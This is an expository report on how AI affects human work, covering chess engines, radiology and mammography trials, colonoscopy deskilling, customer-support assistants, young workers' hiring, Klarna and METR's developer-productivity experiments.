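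Draws also limit how much a human partner could add to an engine. Regan argues in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* that if a strong engine can always draw some share of its games, no opponent can earn a rating far above it by playing it. Suppose an engine draws 80% of its games against a perfect player and loses the rest. It scores 40%, which puts the perfect player only about 70 rating points ahead, and no human partner could add more than that.

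A direct test would give a team and an engine the same software, hardware and thinking time, and have them play enough games to reveal a small difference. Such research is scarce. Ciancarini and Pareschi mapped 84 recent lines of chess research, and only seven evaluated human-AI synergy. A person very likely adds little or nothing to a modern engine, but the evidence for this is mostly indirect.

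### Chess and other work

If chess is typical, a human-machine team can keep beating the machine alone for years after the machine has passed the best person, then lose its advantage as the machine improves further. One reader objected that results from games with limited options and full information don't carry over to everything people do. Gwern replied that Cowen and Kasparov should then not have generalised from chess when it favoured teams. He has a point, since anyone who sets aside the later history of chess as a special case must also set aside the 2005 tournament.

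Chess differs from most jobs, though, in having fixed rules and a result that nobody disputes, so an engine can learn from millions of games against itself. A lawyer's client may not know at first what they want, may leave out an important fact, and may not find out for years whether the advice was good. People have more to contribute to work like that, and software gets less feedback to learn from, so teams may keep their advantage for longer than they did in chess.

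In a tournament, a partner who adds even a tiny amount of strength is worth having, because first prize goes to whoever is slightly better. A firm has to pay wages, so it may stop using human-AI teams well before the human contribution falls to zero.

Professional human chess has survived the rise of engines. Top players now prepare with them and can learn from them in other ways. Ciancarini and Pareschi describe an experiment in which four elite grandmasters improved after studying concepts that researchers had extracted from the chess program AlphaZero. But consulting an engine during an ordinary tournament game is cheating. The audience wants to see what people can do by themselves. The chess.com blog post *Why Computers Didn't Ruin Chess (And Why They Might Yet)* argues that people watch to see players struggle against each other under pressure, and that hardly anyone watches for optimal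 play.

Spectators value human play for its own sake, and better engines don't remove that demand. It protects players from replacement but gives them no role in a team with engines, since spectators want the engine kept out of the game. It also supports few full-time players, because audiences mostly follow the stars.

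## Radiologists and image-reading AI

Radiologists are doctors who diagnose disease from X-rays and other medical images. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most. He compared them to the cartoon coyote that has already run off the cliff but hasn't looked down, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls no objections from the other speakers on stage.

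Gans separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. The prediction could be right and the advice wrong if software read images better than any doctor but hospitals still needed more doctors. Hinton told the New York Times in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, and he now expects radiologists to work with AI.

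Hinton's ten years ended in 2026, with the United States short of radiologists. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports an economist's estimate that their number grew by about 10% over the decade. One recruiting site listed 7,469 open radiology jobs in May 2026, including 1,470 that had been open for more than 60 days. Average pay rose 9% in a year to $571,000 in 2025. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had 400 radiologists by 2025, 55% more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. Training often takes five or six years, so a doctor who ignored Hinton's advice in 2016 would have qualified in about 2022, when employers were competing to hire radiologists. His advice was clearly bad, but the job figures are weak evidence about his prediction because they don't measure how well software reads images.

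### Why hospitals still need radiologists

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 count of 119 AI products from 55 companies. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved 46 of the products. The FDA's public list of AI devices has since passed 1,000, and most of them are for radiology. Approval doesn't mean that doctors use a product much, but about 60% of the 227 radiologists in an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues had worked with AI tools before. The radiologists were not a representative group, and only 14% were based in the United States.

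Many of these tools are narrow. CheXpert, the program in that experiment, gives probabilities for 14 common chest conditions. A radiologist looking at the same X-ray has to notice anything wrong, including conditions too rare to supply thousands of training images. If someone has to examine the whole image anyway, a program that checks for 14 conditions won't save much time. In the experiment, CheXpert's predictions made the radiologists about 4% slower.

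Software may also perform worse in a new hospital, where the scanners and patients differ from those at the hospital that supplied its training images. A test at that original hospital can't reveal the problem. CheXpert was trained on Stanford's X-rays and the experiment used Stanford's patients, so its good results don't guarantee that it would do as well at another hospital.

Payment rules would be an obstacle even for a program without these faults. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programmes, pay for a radiology study only if a licensed physician does the final reading. It is also unclear who would be responsible if software working alone missed a tumour. These are strong reasons to keep some radiologists, but not to keep as many as before, since AI might let each one read and sign more reports.

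Besides reading scans, radiologists advise other doctors and monitor patients, and some carry out procedures. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, says that people who predicted the end of radiology confused reading scans with the whole job. The economist Christoph Herpfer told Quiroz-Gutierrez that when software takes over one or two tasks, doctors spend more time on the others. That keeps everyone employed only if there is enough other work to fill the time, and some radiologists have more of it than others. Jeff Chang, a former emergency radiologist, used to read between 150 and 200 studies in a night shift, which would be one every three or four minutes in a ten-hour shift.

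The last reason is growing demand. American radiologists' caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes this partly to AI that makes scans cheaper and faster to produce. That kind of AI complements radiologists, as cash machines once complemented bank tellers, because every extra scan needs a reader. But the population also aged and more people had health insurance, and the 25% figure doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

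Growth on that scale can absorb a good deal of automation. Chang co-founded Rad AI, whose software drafts the conclusions of reports and is meant to save a radiologist nearly an hour per shift. Saving a full hour on a nine-hour shift would make room for about 12% more work, only half the increase in caseloads.

Better software would fix the tools' narrowness and their poor performance in new hospitals, but it would not change the payment rules, and it might increase demand further. So radiologists' jobs have depended only partly on the limits of AI, while the MIT brief's case for teams rested mainly on those limits.

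### When radiologists see the AI's prediction

Agarwal and colleagues tested the arrangement that Hinton now expects, in which a radiologist reads an image with AI's help. Their 227 radiologists, most of them recruited through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, diagnosed past patients from chest X-rays. For each X-ray, the researchers varied whether the radiologist saw CheXpert's predictions and whether the radiologist saw the patient's clinical history, which CheXpert doesn't use. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists as the right answer.

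The main results concern two broad findings, cloudy patches in the lungs and abnormalities around the heart. CheXpert alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its predictions moved the radiologists' own estimates about 18% closer to CheXpert's, but on average didn't make them more accurate. The clinical history, by contrast, reduced their error by 4%. There was no augmentation on average, let alone synergy, although the two sources of information complemented each other. The researchers estimate that someone who combined them perfectly would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists.

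The average conceals two opposite effects. CheXpert's predictions helped when it was confident that a condition was absent, and did harm when it was uncertain. Extra information shouldn't make a person worse on average if they use it correctly, so Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists were using it:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(radiologist's own odds).

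The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the AI's prediction is for a patient who has the condition than for one who doesn't. Someone who reasons perfectly would have *b* and *d* both equal to 1, and would adjust the strength to account for what they had already seen. The best estimates for the radiologists were 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*, so they gave the AI's evidence far too little weight compared with their own. They also treated it as independent of their own impression, even though both came from the same X-ray.

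Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of a condition, and the AI's prediction is eight times more likely if the patient has the condition than if not. If the AI has picked up something she missed, she should raise her estimate to 67%, but with the weights above she raises it to only about 34%. If the AI has instead responded to a shadow she had already taken into account, its prediction adds nothing and she should stay at 20%, but she again goes up to about 34%. Agarwal and colleagues show that giving the AI too little weight would, by itself, only make its help less useful, but counting the same evidence twice can make a diagnosis worse.

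They then worked out the best way to assign cases of cloudy patches in the lungs, using the AI's prediction to decide who should read each one. They assumed that a radiologist's reading costs $10 and the AI's costs nothing. If missing a diagnosis costs less than $100, the AI should handle almost every case alone. If it costs much more, radiologists should read about half of the cases, most of them without seeing the AI's prediction. By these estimates, a department could have synergy even though its radiologists and software rarely work on the same case.

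The calculation treats each condition separately, so its result probably looks better than it would in practice. If the AI is confident about a patient's lungs but uncertain about her heart, a radiologist still has to open the X-ray. The radiologists might also have learned to use the predictions better with more practice. They had seen only 50 example cases beforehand, and 48% of the radiologists did improve with the AI's help.

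### Sorting mammograms in Sweden

European breast-screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to this standard procedure or to screening with AI support (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms at each score. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10.

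The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists had instructions to read the mammogram before switching on the marks. For the riskiest 1%, they were to call the woman back for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, later added interval cancers, which screening didn't detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. These allow an estimate of sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared.

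| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings, and screening found 29% more cancers per woman with almost the same false-alarm rate. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, but the result still passed the trial's main test, which was to rule out AI support being more than 20% worse on this measure.

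The gain in sensitivity may overstate the benefit to patients. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but the rates in the table imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have been found before the next screening. Finding some of them early will have helped the patient. Others might never have caused harm, which would make treating them unnecessary, but they still count towards sensitivity. Reassuringly, Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade cancers still confined to the milk ducts. The next screening rounds should provide more evidence, since the AI group ought to have fewer cancers left to find.

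In MASAI, one radiologist with AI, plus a second for the riskiest tenth of mammograms, did at least as well as two radiologists without AI. The trial can't show synergy because it had no group in which the AI read alone.

That seems to conflict with the chest X-ray experiment, where AI assistance brought no benefit on average. The radiologists in that experiment had to decide how much weight to give each prediction. In MASAI, the score also determined how many people read the mammogram, and that part of the benefit didn't depend on anyone interpreting the score correctly. But the Swedish radiologists saw scores and marks too, and they probably used them well, since sorting alone would be unlikely to find more cancers with fewer readings. It may have helped that they were looking for a single disease, that 11 of the 16 read more than 5,000 mammograms a year, and that they formed an opinion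 before seeing the marks. The trial changed all of this at once, so its results can't separate the effects.

The AI group needed about 48,000 fewer readings, and this is the result that matters for radiologists' jobs. Where radiologists are scarce, they can spend the time saved on other patients, as the lead author, Jessie Gommers, recommended in comments quoted by AJMC (2026). A country with enough radiologists might hire fewer of them. *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow* (Louis, Wakelin and colleagues, 2026) points out that American screening uses only one reader to begin with, so it has less to gain from this method. Software could save readings there only by reading some mammograms alone.

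### Whether doctors lose their skills

A lone reader who checks the software's work has to stay good at reading images. The most discussed evidence that doctors may lose this kind of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can point out suspected growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such software. They compared colonoscopies the doctors did without the software in the three months before its introduction with those they did without it in the three months after.

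The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795) before and 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that this fall of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 and remained after statistical adjustment for other factors.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) summarises the published objections. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. The study included only nineteen doctors, and it didn't report how long they took to withdraw the camera, which is when they do most of the searching. Neither the number of adenomas per colonoscopy nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which would be odd if the doctors had lost skill. This last objection is weaker for advanced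 growths, because they are rarer and a study of this size could easily miss a decline. The difference between the patients is more serious. Nobody randomly chose which patients would have a colonoscopy without AI, so the fall may have had little to do with the doctors.

A later trial found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* followed seven inexperienced and six experienced doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used similar software. The inexperienced doctors' polyp detection rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software and was 36.3% after it was removed, not significantly different from their starting rate. The experienced doctors' rate didn't change significantly. The software hadn't helped them much, so they may never have relied on it, and more useful software might have a different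 effect. Deskilling is plausible, but there is still little evidence for it in medicine.

### Reading without a radiologist

The law allows some autonomous reading. In 2018 the FDA authorised a program that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting them. In Europe, the company Oxipit obtained certification in 2022 for software that reports on some normal chest X-rays by itself. In American radiology, however, public insurers still required a physician's final reading in 2026, which leaves hospitals little financial reason to let software read alone. Agarwal and colleagues note that FDA-approved tools for clinical decisions typically support a doctor.

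Breast screening is probably the area of radiology closest to fully autonomous reading. Several programmes in Sweden and Denmark already use AI, mostly because they can't find enough radiologists, and Norway, Australia and the UK are running trials, according to ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*. At least one radiologist read every mammogram in the MASAI trial, so it didn't test fully autonomous reading.

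Transpara gave about 70% of the mammograms a score of 1 to 7, which it classed as low risk. If the software had cleared all of these alone, the radiologists in the AI group would have done about 24,000 readings instead of 61,248. That would have been 78% fewer than under the standard procedure. But screening would have missed any cancers that the single reader found among the low-risk mammograms. A health service would need to know how many of these cancers there were, and how dangerous they were, before it removed that reader.

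## Customer support and the hiring of young workers

Customer-support agents, unlike radiologists, have no payment rules protecting their jobs. Their employers also usually keep records of their conversations, which give software plenty to learn from. The best-known evidence from a real workplace that AI helps workers comes from customer support. It is also one of the occupations that employ fewer young Americans than when ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

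### An assistant trained on the best agents

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 customer support agents who answered technical questions by chat for a large company that sells business software. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines, and a typical chat lasted about 40 minutes. Starting mainly in late 2020, 1,636 of the 5,172 agents got an assistant built on GPT-3, an early large language model (a program that learns to write by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text). The assistant followed each chat and suggested replies, which the agent could use, edit or ignore.

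The company couldn't give everyone the assistant at once. Its budget was limited, and only two people were available to train the agents. Members of the same team therefore started in different months, so the economists could compare agents who had the assistant with colleagues who didn't have it yet. They estimated

output of agent *i* in month *t* = *a*ᵢ + *d*ₜ + *b* × (1 with the assistant, 0 without) + experience + error.

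Here *a*ᵢ is how good the agent is without the assistant, *d*ₜ is anything that affects everyone in that month, such as tax season, and *b* is the effect of the assistant. The *a*ᵢ term matters because managers tended to give the assistant to better agents. Including it and the allowance for experience lowers the estimated gain from 24% to 15%, or 0.30 more problems solved an hour from a base of 1.97.

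Agents finished each chat faster and handled more chats at once, while customer satisfaction hardly changed. The least skilled fifth of agents solved 36% more problems an hour. The most skilled fifth solved no more than before, and the quality of their chats fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant. (The working paper of April 2023 gave gains of 14% on average and 34% for novices, and people still often quote those figures.)

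The likely reason is that the assistant passed on what the best agents did. Its makers trained it on past chats labelled with their outcomes, and gave extra weight to chats by top performers. These agents, for example, ask more questions before suggesting a solution, which keeps them from solving the wrong problem. The best agents already did what the assistant recommended, which would explain why they gained nothing. The economists also found that weaker agents began to write more like stronger ones. Agents who followed the most suggestions in their first month gained about 25%, compared with 10% for those who followed the fewest, though the two groups may have differed in other ways.

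The economists used occasional breakdowns of the assistant to check whether agents were learning or just copying. After three months with the assistant, agents handled chats faster than they had before, even while it was down. Only agents who had followed its suggestions closely from the start showed this improvement. Breakdowns were rare, so the estimates are rough, but they suggest that agents gained skills by using AI, contrary to the fear that doctors lose theirs by relying on it.

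People had good reasons to take this as strong evidence for augmentation. The agents were doing their real jobs, for months. Earlier computer systems had mostly helped skilled workers, but this one helped the least skilled. Customers became more polite and asked for a manager less often, and fewer new agents quit. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment with Alibaba's support agents, also found faster chats and higher ratings. But just as many customers came back within three days, so the agents may not have been solving more of the underlying problems. The Alibaba tool also disrupted the best agents' work.

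Neither result is evidence of synergy, which would require a comparison with the AI answering alone. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that their study wasn't designed to show effects on employment or wages. They had no data on how many people the company hired.

### Young workers on American payrolls

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked at employment directly, using monthly records from the payroll company ADP. The records covered between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how well language models could do their tasks and divided them into fifths, from the least exposed to the most.

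The economists found no sign of widespread job losses. Between November 2022 and June 2026, total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. The economists report this as a 19% gap, because 89% of the original employment level is 19% lower than 110% of it. Among workers aged 35 to 49 in the same exposed occupations, employment grew by about 10%.

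Total employment among young workers barely changed, so the 19% gap doesn't mean that 19% of their jobs disappeared. For every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022, 57 were in the more exposed occupations and 43 in the less exposed ones. By June 2026 the numbers were about 51 and 47. Someone who took a less exposed job because she couldn't get an exposed one widens the gap twice, by making one group smaller and the other larger.

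By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. The first version of the paper, from August 2025, led with a 13% decline, but that estimate adjusted for shocks to individual firms, so it isn't comparable with the 19%. Almost all of the gap came from firms hiring fewer young workers in exposed occupations. Young workers already in those occupations didn't leave or lose their jobs more often than before. Base pay hardly changed.

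The economists also compared different kinds of AI use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes an Economic Index that sorts conversations with Claude by type. Roughly speaking, a conversation counts as automation if the user hands the task over and as augmentation if the user works through it with Claude. In occupations where the automation share was one standard deviation higher, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 10% more. A higher augmentation share had no clear effect on young workers and was associated with slightly faster employment growth for workers over 40. Brynjolfsson and colleagues regard this as their most direct evidence that AI is involved, since it is hard to see why high interest rates, for example, would hit young people mainly in the occupations where people use Claude for automation.

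### Remote work and other explanations

Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that none of this proves AI caused the gap. AI-exposed occupations differ from others in many ways, such as having more workers with degrees and more who can work from home. The table shows the gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, for workers aged 22 to 25, after allowing for some of these differences. It covers firms in the data since 2018.

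| Allowing for | Gap, in percentage points | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 | ±7 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 | ±8 |
| Working from home | 15 | ±9 |
| Share of graduates | 9 | ±10 |
| All three | 8 | ±11 |

Adjusting for education changes the estimate the most, and it is unclear whether the adjusted estimate is the right one. If the pandemic damaged the education of recent graduates, employers might be avoiding them for reasons unrelated to AI, and the lower, adjusted figure would be better. But AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case adjusting for education would remove part of the effect the economists are trying to measure.

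The exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic. Their lead over the least exposed grew by about 13 points up to mid-2020, and they have since lost about 30 points. So nearly half of the fall undid the boom. The rest came after the exposed occupations had returned to their old position in late 2022, so a return to normal wouldn't explain it.

ADP's firms may not be typical either. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was about 13 points in ADP's records but about 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The smaller gap could be due to chance. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial firms, but elsewhere they differ too much to justify applying the 19% to the whole economy.

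The most serious rival explanation is remote work. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. When analysed separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the share of new hires who were junior. With both in one equation, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

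Remote work could plausibly hurt beginners because they need more supervision and learn a lot by working alongside senior colleagues, as The Irish Times' *What if remote working, not AI, is to blame* (2026) explains. Both are harder from home, so employers with remote teams have good reason to hire experienced workers. The timing also fits. The economist David Deming points out in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that the decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT. The economist Joshua Mask found lower pay for new workers in occupations suited to remote work, but no consistent harm from exposure to AI, according to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026).

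Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that their gap barely shrinks when they use Lambert and Schindler's own measure of remote work. They also find the gap in occupations that people can't easily do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. When they followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could with ADP's data, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. The disagreement therefore seems to come mostly from differences in the data. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and judged seniority by role, whereas ADP's payroll records include each worker's age.

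On this evidence, AI probably accounts for some of the gap, but nobody has a good estimate of how much. AI can't explain a decline that started before ChatGPT, and remote work alone doesn't easily explain why young tellers and receptionists fell behind too. The two may also work together. Deming suggests that remote work turned routine office tasks into digital packages that could be sent anywhere, which later made them easier to give to AI. The Stanford economists have also become more cautious about timing. In a February follow-up report, they allowed that meaningful effects of AI might have begun anywhere between 2022 and 2024, according to ABC News' *Is AI to blame for hiring woes faced by college graduates?* (2026).

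The unemployment rate for new graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, after a rise of 1.6 percentage points, according to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* points out that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are less likely to work in AI-exposed occupations, and concludes that AI is unlikely to be driving the weak job market. This is a good argument against blaming AI for the general weakness, but a weaker one against the ADP finding, because a graduate who can't get an office job and takes another kind of job isn't unemployed. In the ADP sample, growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the jobs that young people lost in the exposed ones.

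### How helping novices can reduce their hiring

A tool that helps novices most can easily lead employers to hire fewer of them, because high turnover in support work lets employers shrink their staff without firing anyone. Industry estimates suggest that 60% of agents leave each year. Suppose a support centre with 100 agents gives them all an assistant that raises their output by 15%, and the number of chats stays the same. The centre now needs only 87 agents. Since 60 will leave anyway, it hires 47 people that year instead of 60, and about 52 in each later year. The people who lose out are those it would otherwise have hired. If the assistant also makes the job more pleasant, so that fewer agents quit, hiring falls further.

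That assumes the number of chats stays the same, but a company might use the savings to offer chat to more customers. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) makes the same point about banks. When drafting, searching and basic analysis become faster, a bank can shrink its junior team, or keep the team and do more or deeper work.

Many offices could also lose junior jobs more directly. Juniors often prepare a first draft for a senior colleague to correct, and if software can write the draft, the senior colleague may not need the junior. Her judgement then becomes more valuable, because she can apply it to more drafts. This would fit the payroll data, where employment fell among young workers but not older ones.

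But firms could also save money by hiring more beginners and fewer veterans, if a beginner with an AI assistant performs like a veteran without one. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond thought that firms might do this, or might instead build AI systems to replace the agents. American firms don't seem to have favoured beginners so far. However, most of the agents in the original study were outside the United States, so ADP's records can't show what happened to people like them.

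Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and manuals, and complements tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice. Beginners have mostly codified knowledge. The payroll data fit this idea, but the link between codified knowledge and slower employment growth among young workers is no longer statistically significant once they control for education. The support assistant also fits the idea poorly, because it learned some of the top agents' tacit skills from their chats and passed them on to beginners. If other software can do the same, experience will protect senior workers mainly where nobody has recorded what they do.

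Fewer junior jobs could eventually mean fewer experts. A company that trains a beginner pays for it, but a competitor may hire her away once she is good. Each company therefore has an incentive to leave the training to others, and if they all do that, there will be too few senior people to hire in ten years. The support study gives some reason for optimism. Agents without the assistant took eight to ten months to reach 2.5 solved problems an hour, while agents who had it from their first day took two months. A firm could train fewer people and still end up with as many good ones. Nobody knows yet whether this works in professions where people need ten years to become experts, because ChatGPT hasn't been around that long.

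The assistant also depends on experts, because its makers keep training it on the top agents' chats. Those agents followed its suggestions more and more, even though this made their chats slightly worse. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond worry that later versions will have fewer original solutions to learn from, though they saw no decline in the assistant during the study.

### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, used AI to answer customers directly. According to Customer Experience Dive, the company announced in February 2024 that its assistant had handled 2.3 million chats in its first month, two thirds of the total. Fortune (2024) reports that Klarna said the assistant, which runs on OpenAI's technology, was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. The company stopped hiring, and its workforce shrank from 5,000 to 3,800 in a year as people left.

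The following year Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had given too much weight to cost. "What you end up having is lower quality," he told Bloomberg, as quoted in Finextra's *Klarna takes foot off AI gas*. Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again, and many commentators saw this as proof that replacing support staff with AI had failed.

The change was much smaller than that. The new scheme began with two freelance agents, according to Fortune (2025), and Customer Experience Dive reports that AI still handled two thirds of inquiries. The scheme was partly meant to replace some of Klarna's thousands of outsourced agents. Siemiatkowski still expected the company's own staff to fall from 3,000 to 2,500 by the end of the year, according to heise online's *After AI offensive*. By early 2026 Klarna claimed that its assistant did the work of more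 than 850 agents, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*, a page written for investors.

Klarna therefore seems to have automated its routine support and then found that it had neglected the rest. Its figures should be read with some care, because it wanted to impress investors with its use of AI. The fall in its workforce also doesn't show how many support jobs disappeared, because that workforce included every other department and excluded support agents employed by contractors.

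### Automation and augmentation in usage data

People often cite Anthropic's Economic Index as evidence that AI is mostly helping workers. *The AI Skills Shift* (Jadhav and Danve, 2026) used index data up to March 2026 and classed 78.7% of interactions as augmentation and 21.3% as automation. Customer service was the second most exposed of 756 occupations, after computer programming. Jadhav and Danve conclude that people overwhelmingly use AI to enhance human work, which challenges the idea of AI as a "job killer".

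The split between augmentation and automation depends a lot on how one classifies "feedback loops", in which the AI does the work and the user tells it what to fix. Jadhav and Danve count these loops, which make up 32.5% of all interactions, as augmentation. Someone who sees them as supervised automation would put augmentation at 46.2%.

Even a perfect classification of conversations as augmentation or automation would reveal little about the effect on jobs. The assistant in the support study was pure augmentation because a person wrote or approved every message, but it could let a company handle the same chats with 13% fewer agents. Automation can also create work, as it would in the report-writing example if cheaper reports brought in enough new orders, but records of conversations don't show how much more customers will buy.

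The index also covers only Claude, so it excludes Klarna's assistant. It reports shares of interactions without weighting them by the labour they save, so a quick question can count as much as a task that would have taken a day.

Comparisons between occupations are more useful than the overall share. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that young workers fared worse in occupations where automation was more common. But in the same analysis, the augmentation share had no statistically significant link with employment for any age group up to 40, so a young applicant can't infer from an occupation's high augmentation share that firms will be hiring.

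## Programmers and coding agents

In the Anthropic index data, computer programming was the only occupation more exposed to AI than customer service. Programmers have worked with three kinds of AI tool in about four years. Autocomplete tools suggest the next few lines as a programmer types. Interactive agents write and edit code while the programmer watches and gives instructions. Autonomous agents complete a whole task and return the finished change. Researchers have measured the results at several points during this shift, so programming is a good occupation for studying what happens to a human-AI team as the AI does more of the work.

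### A slowdown in early 2025

The best-known experiment on AI and programming found that AI made programmers slower. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran it between February and June 2025 and reported the results in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. The developers had worked on these projects for five years on average. They completed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, which took about two hours each. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models, but they were free to use other tools or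 none.

Allowing AI made tasks take 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut task time by 24%, and after the experiment they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine-learning researchers had predicted a cut of 38% or 39%.

Since the developers could always ignore the AI, they probably often used it without noticing that it was slowing them down. People can't get the best out of a machine without some idea of when it helps. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment had a similar problem, because they couldn't tell how much weight to give the software's predictions.

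The setting was hard for AI. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards. The developers already knew the projects well, and only 44% had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. They also warned that later models might speed up developers even in this setting.

The 19% figure describes the AI coding tools of early 2025, but people still quote it as though it applied to such tools in general. METR no longer thinks it reflects the effect of current tools.

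### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

In August 2025, METR started a larger trial with newer tools. It had 57 developers, including ten of the original 16, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals run from a clear speed-up to a 9% slowdown, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

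The larger problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Selection like this can hide a very large effect. Suppose a developer has eight two-hour tasks on which AI makes no difference, and two 20-hour tasks that would take two hours each with AI. AI would cut her total work from 56 hours to 20. If she submits only the eight short tasks, the trial will show no time savings.

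METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. Some participants ran several agents at once, or did other work while an agent was busy, and found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR thinks its estimates are probably too low, but calls the data "only very weak evidence" of how much developers' speed has changed since the first trial. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a 2026 reanalysis, puts the overall speed-up in METR's data at 6%. The estimate rises to about 20% with deliberately generous allowances for the missing tasks and developers.

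METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials, or trials in which every developer does the same tasks. For now, most newer evidence comes from records of what programmers produce at work.

### A company that tried to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a business software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year. The company would measure productivity by how many pull requests, or proposed code changes, each engineer had merged into the shared code per month. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By then the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

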